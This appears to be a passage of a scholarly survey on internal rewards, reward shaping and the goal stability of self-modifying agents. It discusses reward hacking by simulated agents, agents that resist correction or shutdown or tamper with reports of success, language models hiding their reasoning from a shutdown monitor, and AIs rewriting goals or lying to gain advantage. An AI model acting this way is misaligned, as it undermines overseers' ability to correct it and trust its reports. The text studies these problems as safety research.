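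V(limited, designer's goal) ≤ V(limited, best reward) ≤ V(unlimited, designer's goal) = V(unlimited, best reward).

The limited agent with the best reward is close to bounded optimality, since its designer chooses the program and the reward together. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that it often does strictly better than any limited agent with the designer's goal. They also conjectured that an unlimited agent does equally well with the designer's goal and with the best reward. An unlimited agent can already act in whatever way scores highest, so changing its goal can't improve its score. Sorg later stated this equality as a result. (The 2010 paper names the wrong pair of agents when it states the equality, but its reasoning fits the pair given here.)

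Finding the best program that a limited agent can run is usually intractable, so the experiments use one ordinary program and change only its reward. They can show that a different goal improves that program, but not that it would improve the best one.

### Looking for worms

In the first experiment, an agent moves around nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The agent can see the worm, and it plans by working out the results of its possible moves a fixed number of steps ahead. From some squares, it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. An agent that looks less far ahead sees no difference between its moves there, so it moves at random.

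Sorg and colleagues gave the agent an internal reward with two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c).

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from one step ago brings no bonus, repeating one from two steps ago brings 0.5b, and repeating one from 20 steps ago brings 0.95b. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives the designer's goal. When b is positive, an agent that can't foresee a meal tries actions it hasn't taken lately. It searches the corridors systematically instead of going back and forth in one of them, so the worm comes within its planning range sooner.

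The researchers looked for the best a and b at every planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested each agent for 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan moves at random whatever its goal. It also made no difference at depth 8 or above, where the agent with the designer's goal already acted optimally. Changing the reward helped most at intermediate depths. In some cases, it helped at least as much as planning two moves further ahead.

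In the second experiment, the agent can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it sees a worm only when they are both on the same square. It also keeps no record of where it has looked since its last meal. The unlimited agent in the table can't see distant worms either, but it does keep such a record.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, with the designer's goal | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
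| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited, with the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The agent with the designer's goal does far worse than one that moves at random. It learns from experience that worms turn up in certain places, but it ignores the fact that it has just looked in one of them, so it keeps going back to the same spot. The best internal reward has a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. The bonus for variety has to be this large to outweigh the agent's false expectation that there is a worm nearby.

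Two more experiments give the agent a faulty model of its world. In one, it can't tell apart the two squares of a dark room. With the designer's goal, it keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side sometimes, and averages 0.0138 worms per step. With an internal reward that penalises it for visiting places where its predictions fail, it takes the long way round and averages 0.0895. In the other experiment, a strong fan blows the agent away from the worm. A single reward with rounded weights works well in both worlds.

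The researchers built these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about other tasks. But they also found gains on a standard problem that others had designed, in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm.

### When the agent gets stronger

If the benefit of a different goal disappears as an agent's limits are lifted, a goal that suits a weak agent may mislead the same agent once it is stronger. The worm experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose a new reward for each planning depth. A rough calculation with the weights from the second experiment shows how it could happen. Suppose a stronger agent could eat a worm every 9 steps by repeating each of its actions every 9 steps. Its internal reward would average about 0.90 per step. If it wandered more, repeating each action only every 40 steps and eating half as often, its reward would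 average about 0.97. A good enough planner would therefore choose to wander, even though the designer would get half as many worms.

An experiment in Sorg's thesis tests this more directly. An agent can eat worms, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, which she values at 1 each. Learning to fish is harder and takes the agent about 12,000 steps. An agent that lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has too little time left to profit from fishing, so the best reward to give it reverses the designer's preferences, with a high reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favours fish and penalises eating worms.

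Sorg gave one agent the reward that worked best over 25,000 steps and another the reward that worked best over 26,000. The first agent soon settled on eating worms. The second scored lower at first, but it overtook the first by step 26,000 and kept gaining at a faster rate. A designer who underestimated how long her agent would have to learn could therefore give it a goal that kept it from ever doing what she most wanted.

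People may have inherited goals of this kind. Sorg cites the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who explain the fear of snakes as compensation for our ancestors' limited ability to tell dangerous snakes from harmless ones. The fear persists even when people know a snake is harmless.

Some internal rewards adjust as the agent improves. The penalty for failed predictions shrinks as predictions get better, so an agent that learned to find its way through the dark room would no longer have a reason to avoid it. The bonus for variety does not depend on the agent's abilities in this way.

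### Rewards that an agent can exploit

An added reward can also go wrong from the start. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, with a small extra reward for heading in the right direction. As Sorg recounts, the cyclist rode in circles until they added a penalty for heading the wrong way. Before that, it had earned the bonus on part of each circle without losing any reward on the rest.

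Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that doesn't create such loopholes. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ, usually just below 1, for each step of delay. Suppose for simplicity that γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 50 metres away to 40 then earns 10, and riding back loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing.

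The discounted extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total then depends only on the first state, so it can't affect which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about the environment.

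Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that several common learning methods make the same updates with this kind of shaping as they would without it if the potentials were added to their initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much the shaping helps depends on the agent's other initial estimates and on the rewards from the task itself.

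### Shaping for agents that learn

Potentials that depend only on the agent's current state can't reward it for what it has learned. Researchers often add rewards for curiosity instead, but agents can exploit these too. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may keep watching a television that changes channels at random.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theory by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history, and therefore on what it has learned. They proved that shaping of this form never changes which way of learning is best, and that no other form guarantees this. They warn that more powerful algorithms may be better at finding behaviour that earns the added rewards at the expense of the real ones.

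This result concerns the choice of a learning method, while a second theorem covers the policy that an ordinary agent ends up with. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the policy that earns the most shaped reward will eventually be as close as the designer likes to the best policy for the real reward. In one of their examples, an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. Once the agent has tried them all, the potential stays at 100 and the extra reward is the same whatever the agent does. In their simulation, this shaping made the agent try more levers, and it still settled on the rewarding one. When the agent was instead given a bonus for varied behaviour, it kept switching between that lever and others.

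They found a similar contrast in a task where a car must build up momentum in a valley to reach a flag on one of the slopes. When they rewarded the car at each step for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the run and the bonuses. Using the same distance as a potential removed the loophole but didn't speed up learning. With a potential based on the furthest distance the car had reached so far, it learned to reach the flag sooner.

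### Safe rewards and useful ones

Rewards that meet the conditions of the second theorem eventually stop influencing what the agent does. A designer wants this if the agent's only limit is inexperience. But the worm-hunting agent can't keep track of where it has looked, and more experience won't change that. Its bonus for variety helps because it never fades. If it did, the agent would get stuck at the same spot again.

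Sorg found a related weakness in ordinary potentials. If two equally long routes lead to the same square, a potential adds the same total to both, even if one route passes several pits, whereas other rewards can penalise the risky route. This matters for agents that plan by simulating a few possible futures, because they misjudge the route as well as its end. In small mazes with pits, such agents did better with unrestricted rewards than with potentials. In the board game Othello, unrestricted rewards had an advantage when the agent looked 16 moves ahead, but no clear one at 2 or 32.

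A designer could instead let the agent revise its reward as it acts. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) split an agent's computing time between one part that acts and another that chooses a reward for the acting part, judged by the designer's goal. Searching for a good reward uses time that the agent could have spent planning. In a worm-hunting task, the split agent did better than an ordinary agent with the designer's goal when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, and worse when they had more. In Othello, the split agent won more games for the same computing time.

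Since the designer's goal still determines the reward, this arrangement could in principle replace a goal that the agent has outgrown. However, in one experiment, a method that chose a reward to suit each situation did badly when a simulated taxi driver was still learning how its world worked, possibly because the driver's behaviour kept changing as it learned. The same method helped considerably when the driver already had this knowledge.

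## Whether an agent that can change itself keeps its goals

The split agent revises its reward but can't change the designer's goal, which it uses to judge each revision. An agent that could rewrite its whole program could also replace that goal. Several writers on AI have argued that a capable agent would keep its goal, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has.

### The case for lasting goals

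The best-known version of the argument is in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). The paper defines a "drive" as a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and it lists protecting the system's own goals as one. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent expects to save 500 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 500 if it changes. Burning them would be a success under the new goal, but the agent refuses because it makes the choice using its current goal.

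Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same argument about final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will often change its lesser goals as it learns, just as a chess player who still wants to win gives up an attack that isn't working. Bostrom considers protecting final goals even more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, because such a program has little reason to keep a particular copy running as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

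Both writers allow exceptions. An agent may have goals about its own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate. If a complicated goal takes up a lot of memory, the agent may delete parts it never expects to use. It may also gain by adopting a goal that other agents can see, as the firms with distorted preferences did.

People seem to be a harder case. Someone who doesn't care much for children now may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who values her child in that way, or want the experience of being a parent. That may be right, but if a hidden goal can explain every willing change of goals, we can predict little from the argument until we know everything the agent wants.

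### Three ways to value the future

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when either assumption fails. At each step, their agent chooses an action and any policy or goal for the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor of γ. Everitt and colleagues score the agent by its first goal, which they assume is what the designer wanted.

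One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives every situation the maximum utility of 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that, by the original goal, good play earns an average of 0.6 per step and careless play earns 0.1. The agent makes a good move now in either case, but if it changes its goal, it will play carelessly from the next step on. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value keeping the goal and changing it.

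| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present goal, allowing for how the change will alter its actions | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people may struggle to stop it. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its goal or damage its program by accident. Only the realistic agent sees a reason to leave its goal alone.

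Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original goal, in the situations the agent actually reaches. It may still make harmless changes to its program, for example to run faster. The designer therefore doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which might also discourage useful changes. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which doesn't rule out other optimal policies that make harmful changes.

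Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents serve their first goal well, since that goal is what they maximise. I think the failures are more informative. They show that intelligence alone doesn't protect a goal, because a hedonistic agent could predict the future brilliantly and would still type the command. Everitt and colleagues consider this a danger for systems built around reinforcement learning. Ordinary learning, however, doesn't count as self-modification in their model. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so an agent can follow one policy throughout its life and still act differently as it gains experience.

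The theorem also does not cover tampering with evidence. A realistic agent whose goal is to receive reports of victory would keep that goal, but it might alter the chess program to report victories it hadn't won. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot that counts its wins. If its goal is to raise the count, it can do so without playing, but if its goal is to win games, it has no reason to inflate the count.

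Keeping the first goal can cause trouble. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to stop that learning. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

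### Four kinds of imperfection

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues is about an agent that always chooses the best option by its own goal and beliefs, which a bounded agent can't do in a complex world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and asked how much a small imperfection could cost. They considered four kinds:

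- Imperfect choice: the agent may take an option whose expected utility is up to ε below the best.
- Wrong goals: the utility it assigns to a step may be off by up to ε.
- Wrong beliefs: the probability it gives to any set of possible next observations may be off by up to ε.
- Impatience: it discounts the future by γ when the correct factor is a larger number, γ*.

Agents with only the last three imperfections choose perfectly by their own goals, beliefs and discounting. The loss at a given step is the most expected future utility the agent could still attain from its situation, minus what it will actually get. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can lose at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The table gives the worst case for each imperfection, where k = −1/log₂ γ.

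| Imperfection | Largest loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice, at step t | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1.7 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong goals | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at any step |
| Impatience | about (2 × γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*) | about 0.84 if γ* is 0.91, about 87 if γ* is 0.99 |

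These are upper limits, but Tětek and colleagues show that, for each imperfection, some agent comes within a constant factor of the limit. An agent with slightly wrong goals might see no difference between an action really worth 1 per step and one worth 0.98. If it always takes the second, it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to the full 0.2 after discounting.

Wrong beliefs can do more harm because small errors about each step add up when the agent looks far ahead. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and each step's earnings are discounted by a factor of 0.9 relative to the step before. One setting never breaks the machine, and another has a 0.02 probability of breaking it at each step. An agent that believes this probability is 0.01 for both settings has no reason to prefer the safe one. If it uses the risky one, its expected discounted earnings fall by about 1.53, from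 10 to 8.47.

The losses from impatience are on a different scale, because the maximum loss is about 11 when the correct factor is 0.91 and 100 when it is 0.99. An agent with a factor of 0.9 gives about as much weight to the next six or seven steps as to everything after them, so it will give up the whole later future for a short period of success. If the correct factor is 0.99, the agent loses 87 of the possible 100 by doing this.

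### Why errors of choice grow

Only the loss from imperfect choice gets larger as time passes. At step 1, an agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ. If it is allowed to accept any plan within 0.01 of the best, it may accept one that leaves it 1.7 worse off at step 50. The loss grows by about 11% with each step that brings it closer.

Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that builds up such a loss. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. At each step, its current program takes an action and hands over to the next program. With the numbers above, the first 66 programs take the good action and all the later ones take the worthless one. Viewed from step 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it. Viewed from step 50, the loss is about 1.67, and from step 67 it is 10, which is everything the agent could still have gained.

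An agent that couldn't change itself might also behave well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, if its designers had checked only how well it would do from the start. But if it did almost perfectly from every situation, it would be safe to leave running. The self-modifying agent's first program also does almost perfectly when it is started in many different situations, because each time it begins a new chain of 66 good programs. At step 67, though, the agent is running a program that nobody tested.

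An agent that chooses perfectly but has wrong goals or beliefs would not join such a chain. It would judge any plan with an expected loss, however distant, to be worse than the best plan. Its later programs therefore keep doing what is best by the same slightly mistaken goals and beliefs, and the limit on its loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the measure counts only future loss. An agent can do a great deal of damage without its measured loss ever growing. By step 50, the agent with the risky setting has a 63% chance of having broken the machine. Once the machine is broken, no policy can earn anything, so the agent's loss from then on is zero.

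A small expected loss can also come from a large loss in a rare case. Adapting another of Tětek and colleagues' examples, suppose that a new program works perfectly unless the agent's first observation is one with a probability of 0.001. After that observation, the program fails completely and the agent loses everything from the second step on, a loss of 9 as valued at step 1. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with an error of 0.01 may adopt the program.

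Choosing more accurately delays the worst case only a little. If the error falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a total loss becomes possible at step 89 instead of step 67. Making the agent more patient helps more. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can't lose everything until step 918. If the agent gave equal weight to every step of a finite life, the same reasoning suggests that its expected loss would never exceed the original 0.01, although a rare disaster would still be possible. Tětek and colleagues leave this case to future work. The expected loss can thus grow because the agent discounts later steps, while the people living with it by then do not. Designers may introduce discounting only to make the calculations manageable, without caring any less about the future.

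### How far real systems fit the model

Tětek and colleagues study the worst case because a designer who wants a guarantee has to rule it out. They don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate at this rate. For errors of knowledge, they also show that the typical case can be fairly bad. In environments they constructed, random errors of 0.01 caused an average loss of at least 0.05 for errors about goals and 0.11 for errors about beliefs. They have no such result for imperfect choice. They conjecture that more realistic kinds of error would produce a similar pattern, but the example of the 67 programs requires mistakes that are all in the same direction.

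The more comforting results for wrong goals also rely on a strong assumption, that the goal is off by no more than ε in every situation. Designers more often get a goal right in the situations they thought of and badly wrong in others. The cyclist that earned rewards by riding in circles had a goal like this. The limit of 0.2 doesn't apply to such an agent, and if it chose perfectly, it would preserve the large error along with the rest of its goal.

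The assumption of unlimited self-modification is further from present practice. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, the language model stays frozen, and the agent can change only its prompts, its tools and the code that coordinates them. An agent with these limits may be unable to bring about the worst case, though the upper limits on its loss still hold. Tětek and colleagues think that limited powers might add up to almost unlimited ones over time, especially if an agent can influence its operators or exploit bugs. This is more plausible for an agent that runs for months than for one that answers a question and stops.

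Real agents do choose imperfectly when they change themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), a blind judge compared GPT-4o's supposed improvements to itself with the previous versions at 20 steps sampled from a run of 101, and could not tell them apart at any of those steps. Tětek and colleagues mention that an agent that knew how unreliable its judgement was might refuse any change without a clear benefit, but they point out that its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) regards the theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. It concludes that it is an open question how well goals last when systems built on language models revise themselves many times.

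### Correction from outside

Developers also test, retrain and shut down their systems, whereas Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody intervenes. Even a crude intervention would make a large difference in their model. If the designers restored the original program every 20 steps, and it was within 0.01 of the best in whatever situation it faced at each restoration, the expected loss could never exceed 0.01/0.9¹⁹, or about 0.07.

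This works only if the agent accepts the correction, and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would not. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to remove the incentive to resist correction from nearly any goal. In the main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. One square on its way may trigger a request to shut down, and pressing a button off the direct path prevents such requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it obeys, and pressing the button first is worth 9. An agent that can refuse will go straight to the target and ignore any request, while one that can't will press the button first.

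Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse a request without penalty. The designer then rewards each action with what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. Going straight and accepting now earns 10 plus the bonus, and pressing the button first earns 9 plus the bonus, so the agent goes straight and obeys any request. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal or by changing it.

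Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the old goal until a request arrives. In experiments, the method worked in small grids, and language models prompted with a version of it became much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But the proof is about optimal choices, and the reward depends on predicting what each action would have been worth, so the proof doesn't show how an agent with Tětek and colleagues' first imperfection would behave after changing itself many times.

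An agent could also become harder to correct without resisting correction. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that makes any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Such changes may let it use increasingly complicated models of the world. Past a certain point, its models can fit chance variations in the data, as the forecaster's flexible curve did with London's temperature, and no fixed amount of data can guarantee that the agent learns correctly. The guarantee holds only if the complexity of its models is limited. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to safety. People correct an agent by giving it feedback, and an agent that can no longer generalise from limited feedback may keep making the same mistakes in new situations.

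### Checking each change

If an agent can't be trusted to judge its own changes, an automatic gate could test each one and reject those that aren't improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no gate can always give the right answer if the changes can be any program at all. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the present program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a bad program or rejects a good one. A computer has checked the proof. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that decides partly at random can't keep its error rate to one in three or less for every program.

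The theorem also applies to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which has to know what each possible successor would do. No computable agent can know this for every program. A gate can still keep out all bad changes by rejecting whatever it can't verify, but it will then reject some improvements too.

A gate can do better if it tests a limited list of proposals for a limited time, because it can run them all. But it then guarantees improvement only on the test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, each new version might gain one point during the 1,000 steps of the test and lose two points afterwards. A time limit on testing has much the same effect as heavy discounting in Tětek and colleagues' model, since both ignore losses that are far enough in the future.

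Comparing each version of an agent only with the one before it can miss small changes that add up over many versions. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring language models that improve themselves, therefore measures how far each version has moved from the first. However, a large distance doesn't show whether the agent has become worse or merely different.

### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed code or outside guards will constrain a system at or above human level. He thinks the system would work around them or persuade someone to remove them. He suggests giving it metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

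Goertzel's proposals for stable goals use a theorem about contractions, which are rules that bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. For example, halving a number and adding 3 is a contraction. Repeating it from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, while repeating it from 20 gives 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 6. Goertzel treats self-modification as a rule that turns the probabilities of a system's possible states into new ones. If the rule is a contraction, these probabilities approach fixed values. He only sketches the proofs and doesn't expect a complete solution for realistic systems.

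The theorem implies that the rule for changing goals leads to the same final goals whatever goals the system starts with. A designer who wants her own goal to last would therefore have to build it into the rule, and the system would have to leave the rule alone. Goertzel also considers systems that never settle, whose goals may keep changing as long as they change slowly. Slow change gives people time to notice where the goals are heading, but it doesn't limit how far they eventually go.

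## Leaving an agent's standards open to revision

An agent given bad goals can improve only if those goals can change, though the ability to change is a danger when its designers chose well. Some writers predict that capable agents will rewrite their goals whatever their designers intend. Others recommend building agents whose standards can change, because nobody knows how to write down the right ones.

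### Rewriting a goal to win trust

An agent that judges new goals by its present goal will usually keep the one it has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that adopting a new goal can still serve the present one if other agents will treat the agent better for having it. Omohundro had listed this as an exception, and the firms with distorted preferences gained in the same way. Miller and colleagues expect such cases to be common.

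Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and Alice's help would bring it 100 more of them. It promises her 40 in return. Alice knows that once she had helped, the AI would do better to keep all 100, so she refuses. Now suppose the AI changes its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 50 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. She can now rely on the promise, so she helps, and the AI ends up with 60 more paperclips than if she had refused.

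An agent will usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its current goal, it cares how others treat it, and those others can at least partly see its goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change. As with the firms, a change that others can't see brings no gain.

An agent could make its goal visible by publishing its code. A group of agents could also submit their code to a program that reports only their goals. But an agent might hide a second program that later restores its old goal, and other agents that suspect this will trust its change of goal less. Visibility is also the condition that systems built from neural networks are least likely to meet, because their code is largely learned numbers, with no readable statement of a goal.

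Complete honesty can be a handicap. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell only raids the fields. The AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 3 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will say the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker can never tell whether the castle is strong, so the AI always suffers a raid and loses 3.

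A series of goal changes can also end in disaster by the standard of the original goal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the paperclip AI allies itself with a thumbtack AI, and both adopt a goal that gives half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful AI whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150, so both give in. The first AI now works against paperclips, although it approved each change by the goal it had at the time.

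The agent could have prevented this by adopting a shared goal that ruled out any later change for the worse, as measured by its original goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less, suspecting that the agent could easily stop caring about thumbtacks.

The most extreme prediction concerns many AIs with the same technology, where a slight disadvantage is fatal and they cannot agree to limit the competition. An AI that devotes more of its goal to being a reliable ally or a frightening enemy gains resources from the others. The survivors would therefore give up almost everything they originally wanted, and might all end up with nearly the same goal. This prediction requires all of these conditions at once, but they are in tension. If AIs can see one another's goals well enough to gain from changing their own, they may also see them well enough to enforce a limit on such changes.

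### Reconsidering a final goal

The paperclip AI changes its goal as a move in a bargain. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) argues that an agent might also change its final goal because it had come to understand the world better. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it works without human guidance towards a goal someone else has set, while philosophers usually mean that an agent decides for itself what to live by. Totschnig holds that an artificial agent could be autonomous in this stronger sense, and that the opposite view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He claims only that such an agent is possible, not that anyone can build one today.

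New knowledge can make an agent's goal useless as a guide to action. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that sets out to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven, then concludes that there is no heaven. Nothing it does can now count as success. It could stop acting, or look for the nearest goal that makes sense in its new picture of the world, such as helping people to live well.

The obvious reply is that the agent needs some standard for choosing its new goal. According to Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, Totschnig's agent uses its values to guide the change of goal. Those values then look like the agent's real final goal, and they have not changed. If the agent revises its values too, it must use some further standard, or the change is an accident rather than a judgement.

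This is right about each revision, but it doesn't follow that any one standard survives all of them. Suppose an agent cares about honesty, kindness and fairness. It might relax its rule of honesty because the rule is unkind, later change its idea of kindness because that idea is unfair, and finally revise its idea of fairness in light of the other two. Each step leaves some standard in place, but by the end all three have changed. So Totschnig may be right that an agent can rationally change its final goals, but this gives its designer no assurance about what those goals will become.

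It also leaves open how likely such changes are. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but that is weak evidence about machines. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the paper, suspects that the debate is mostly about which human self-image to project onto future AI, and asks whether this is a sensible aim.

### Learning what counts as correct

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, asks what designers should aim for. By "normativity" he means correct behaviour, roughly what people have in mind when they say "should". His model is how people learn a language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, large bodies of text contain mistakes, and teachers make mistakes too. Children still learn to speak correctly, and some become better speakers than their teachers, whereas a system that only imitated the text would copy its typing errors.

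A designer who can't write down the right goal can have a system learn it from people. She then has to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there may lead the system to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easy to satisfy. She could have it learn how to learn, but this needs a specification as well, and so on without end. Demski wants a system that people can correct at every one of these levels. His requirements fall into three groups:

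- No feedback is perfect. Any piece of it may be wrong, people should be able to give it with less than full confidence, and the system should be able to change its mind about what it meant.
- No measure of success is perfect. The system should be able to learn at every level, and to use what it learns at one level at the others, since people can comment on only a few.
- People should be able to give feedback on reasoning as well as answers. This should apply to every part of the system that can adapt, and the system should generalise from it to similar reasoning.

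Feedback on answers alone can't correct every fault. Suppose a system believes that people value whatever they approve of, by definition. This belief is consistent with every approval, including those the system obtained by manipulation, so no feedback on its answers will show that it is false. People have to be able to tell the system that the belief itself is wrong. A separate component could watch for such beliefs, but nobody would be correcting that component, as Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*.

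Generalising from this kind of feedback is hard. Suppose a system has ten hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.1, and four of them are dangerous in the same way. If someone strikes out one of the four, ordinary Bayesian updating raises the credence of each remaining hypothesis to about 0.11, including the other three dangerous ones. A sensible learner would instead become more suspicious of those three.

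### Feedback that changes its meaning

One of Demski's examples is a person whose feedback gets worse just before lunch. Suppose a system starts with a credence of 0.5 that an answer is good, and treats each of this person's labels as 90% reliable, with independent errors. If she labels the answer bad just before lunch and good in the afternoon, the labels cancel out and the system's credence returns to 0.5.

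The system later notices that her labels from just before lunch match her more careful verdicts only 60% of the time. The afternoon label still gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is good, but the earlier one now gives odds of only 3 to 2 that it is bad. Together, the two labels give odds of 6 to 1 that the answer is good, a credence of about 0.86. The system reached this credence without anyone withdrawing a label or looking at the answer again. It took her careful verdicts for granted, though, and under Demski's requirements it would have to be able to question those too.

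Other feedback varies in meaning as well as reliability. People usually use "weird" to mean unusual but sometimes use it to mean bad, and a system could learn to tell which they meant.

A system that can reinterpret any feedback can also explain away any objection. In his follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski therefore adds the requirement that people always be able to correct the system, and admits that this conflicts with free reinterpretation. As a compromise, he proposes that the system take feedback literally in the first stage of a long process and interpret it more freely in later stages that grow out of the first. He warns that a half-trained system could still ignore feedback on important matters where "it is sure we must be mistaken".

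Each stage uses a quantilizer, a program that picks at random from the best few options in a fairly safe set instead of taking the very best. Suppose one option in 1,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. The risk is at most 1 in 100, even if every catastrophic option ranks near the top. But if each stage's choices become the options for the next, that limit rises to 1 in 10 after two stages, and after three there is no guaranteed limit. Demski thinks that better judgement in the later stages might make up for this. He could not show that it would, and he came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point.

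### Objections to learning at every level

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy (no surname given) reviewed the proposal in 2021. They objected that language has no single standard of correctness. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and the qualities that make a story gripping are not an extension of grammar. A system could write better than people in many ways without coming closer to any one ideal. They also complained that Demski had not defined basic terms such as "feedback" and "process".

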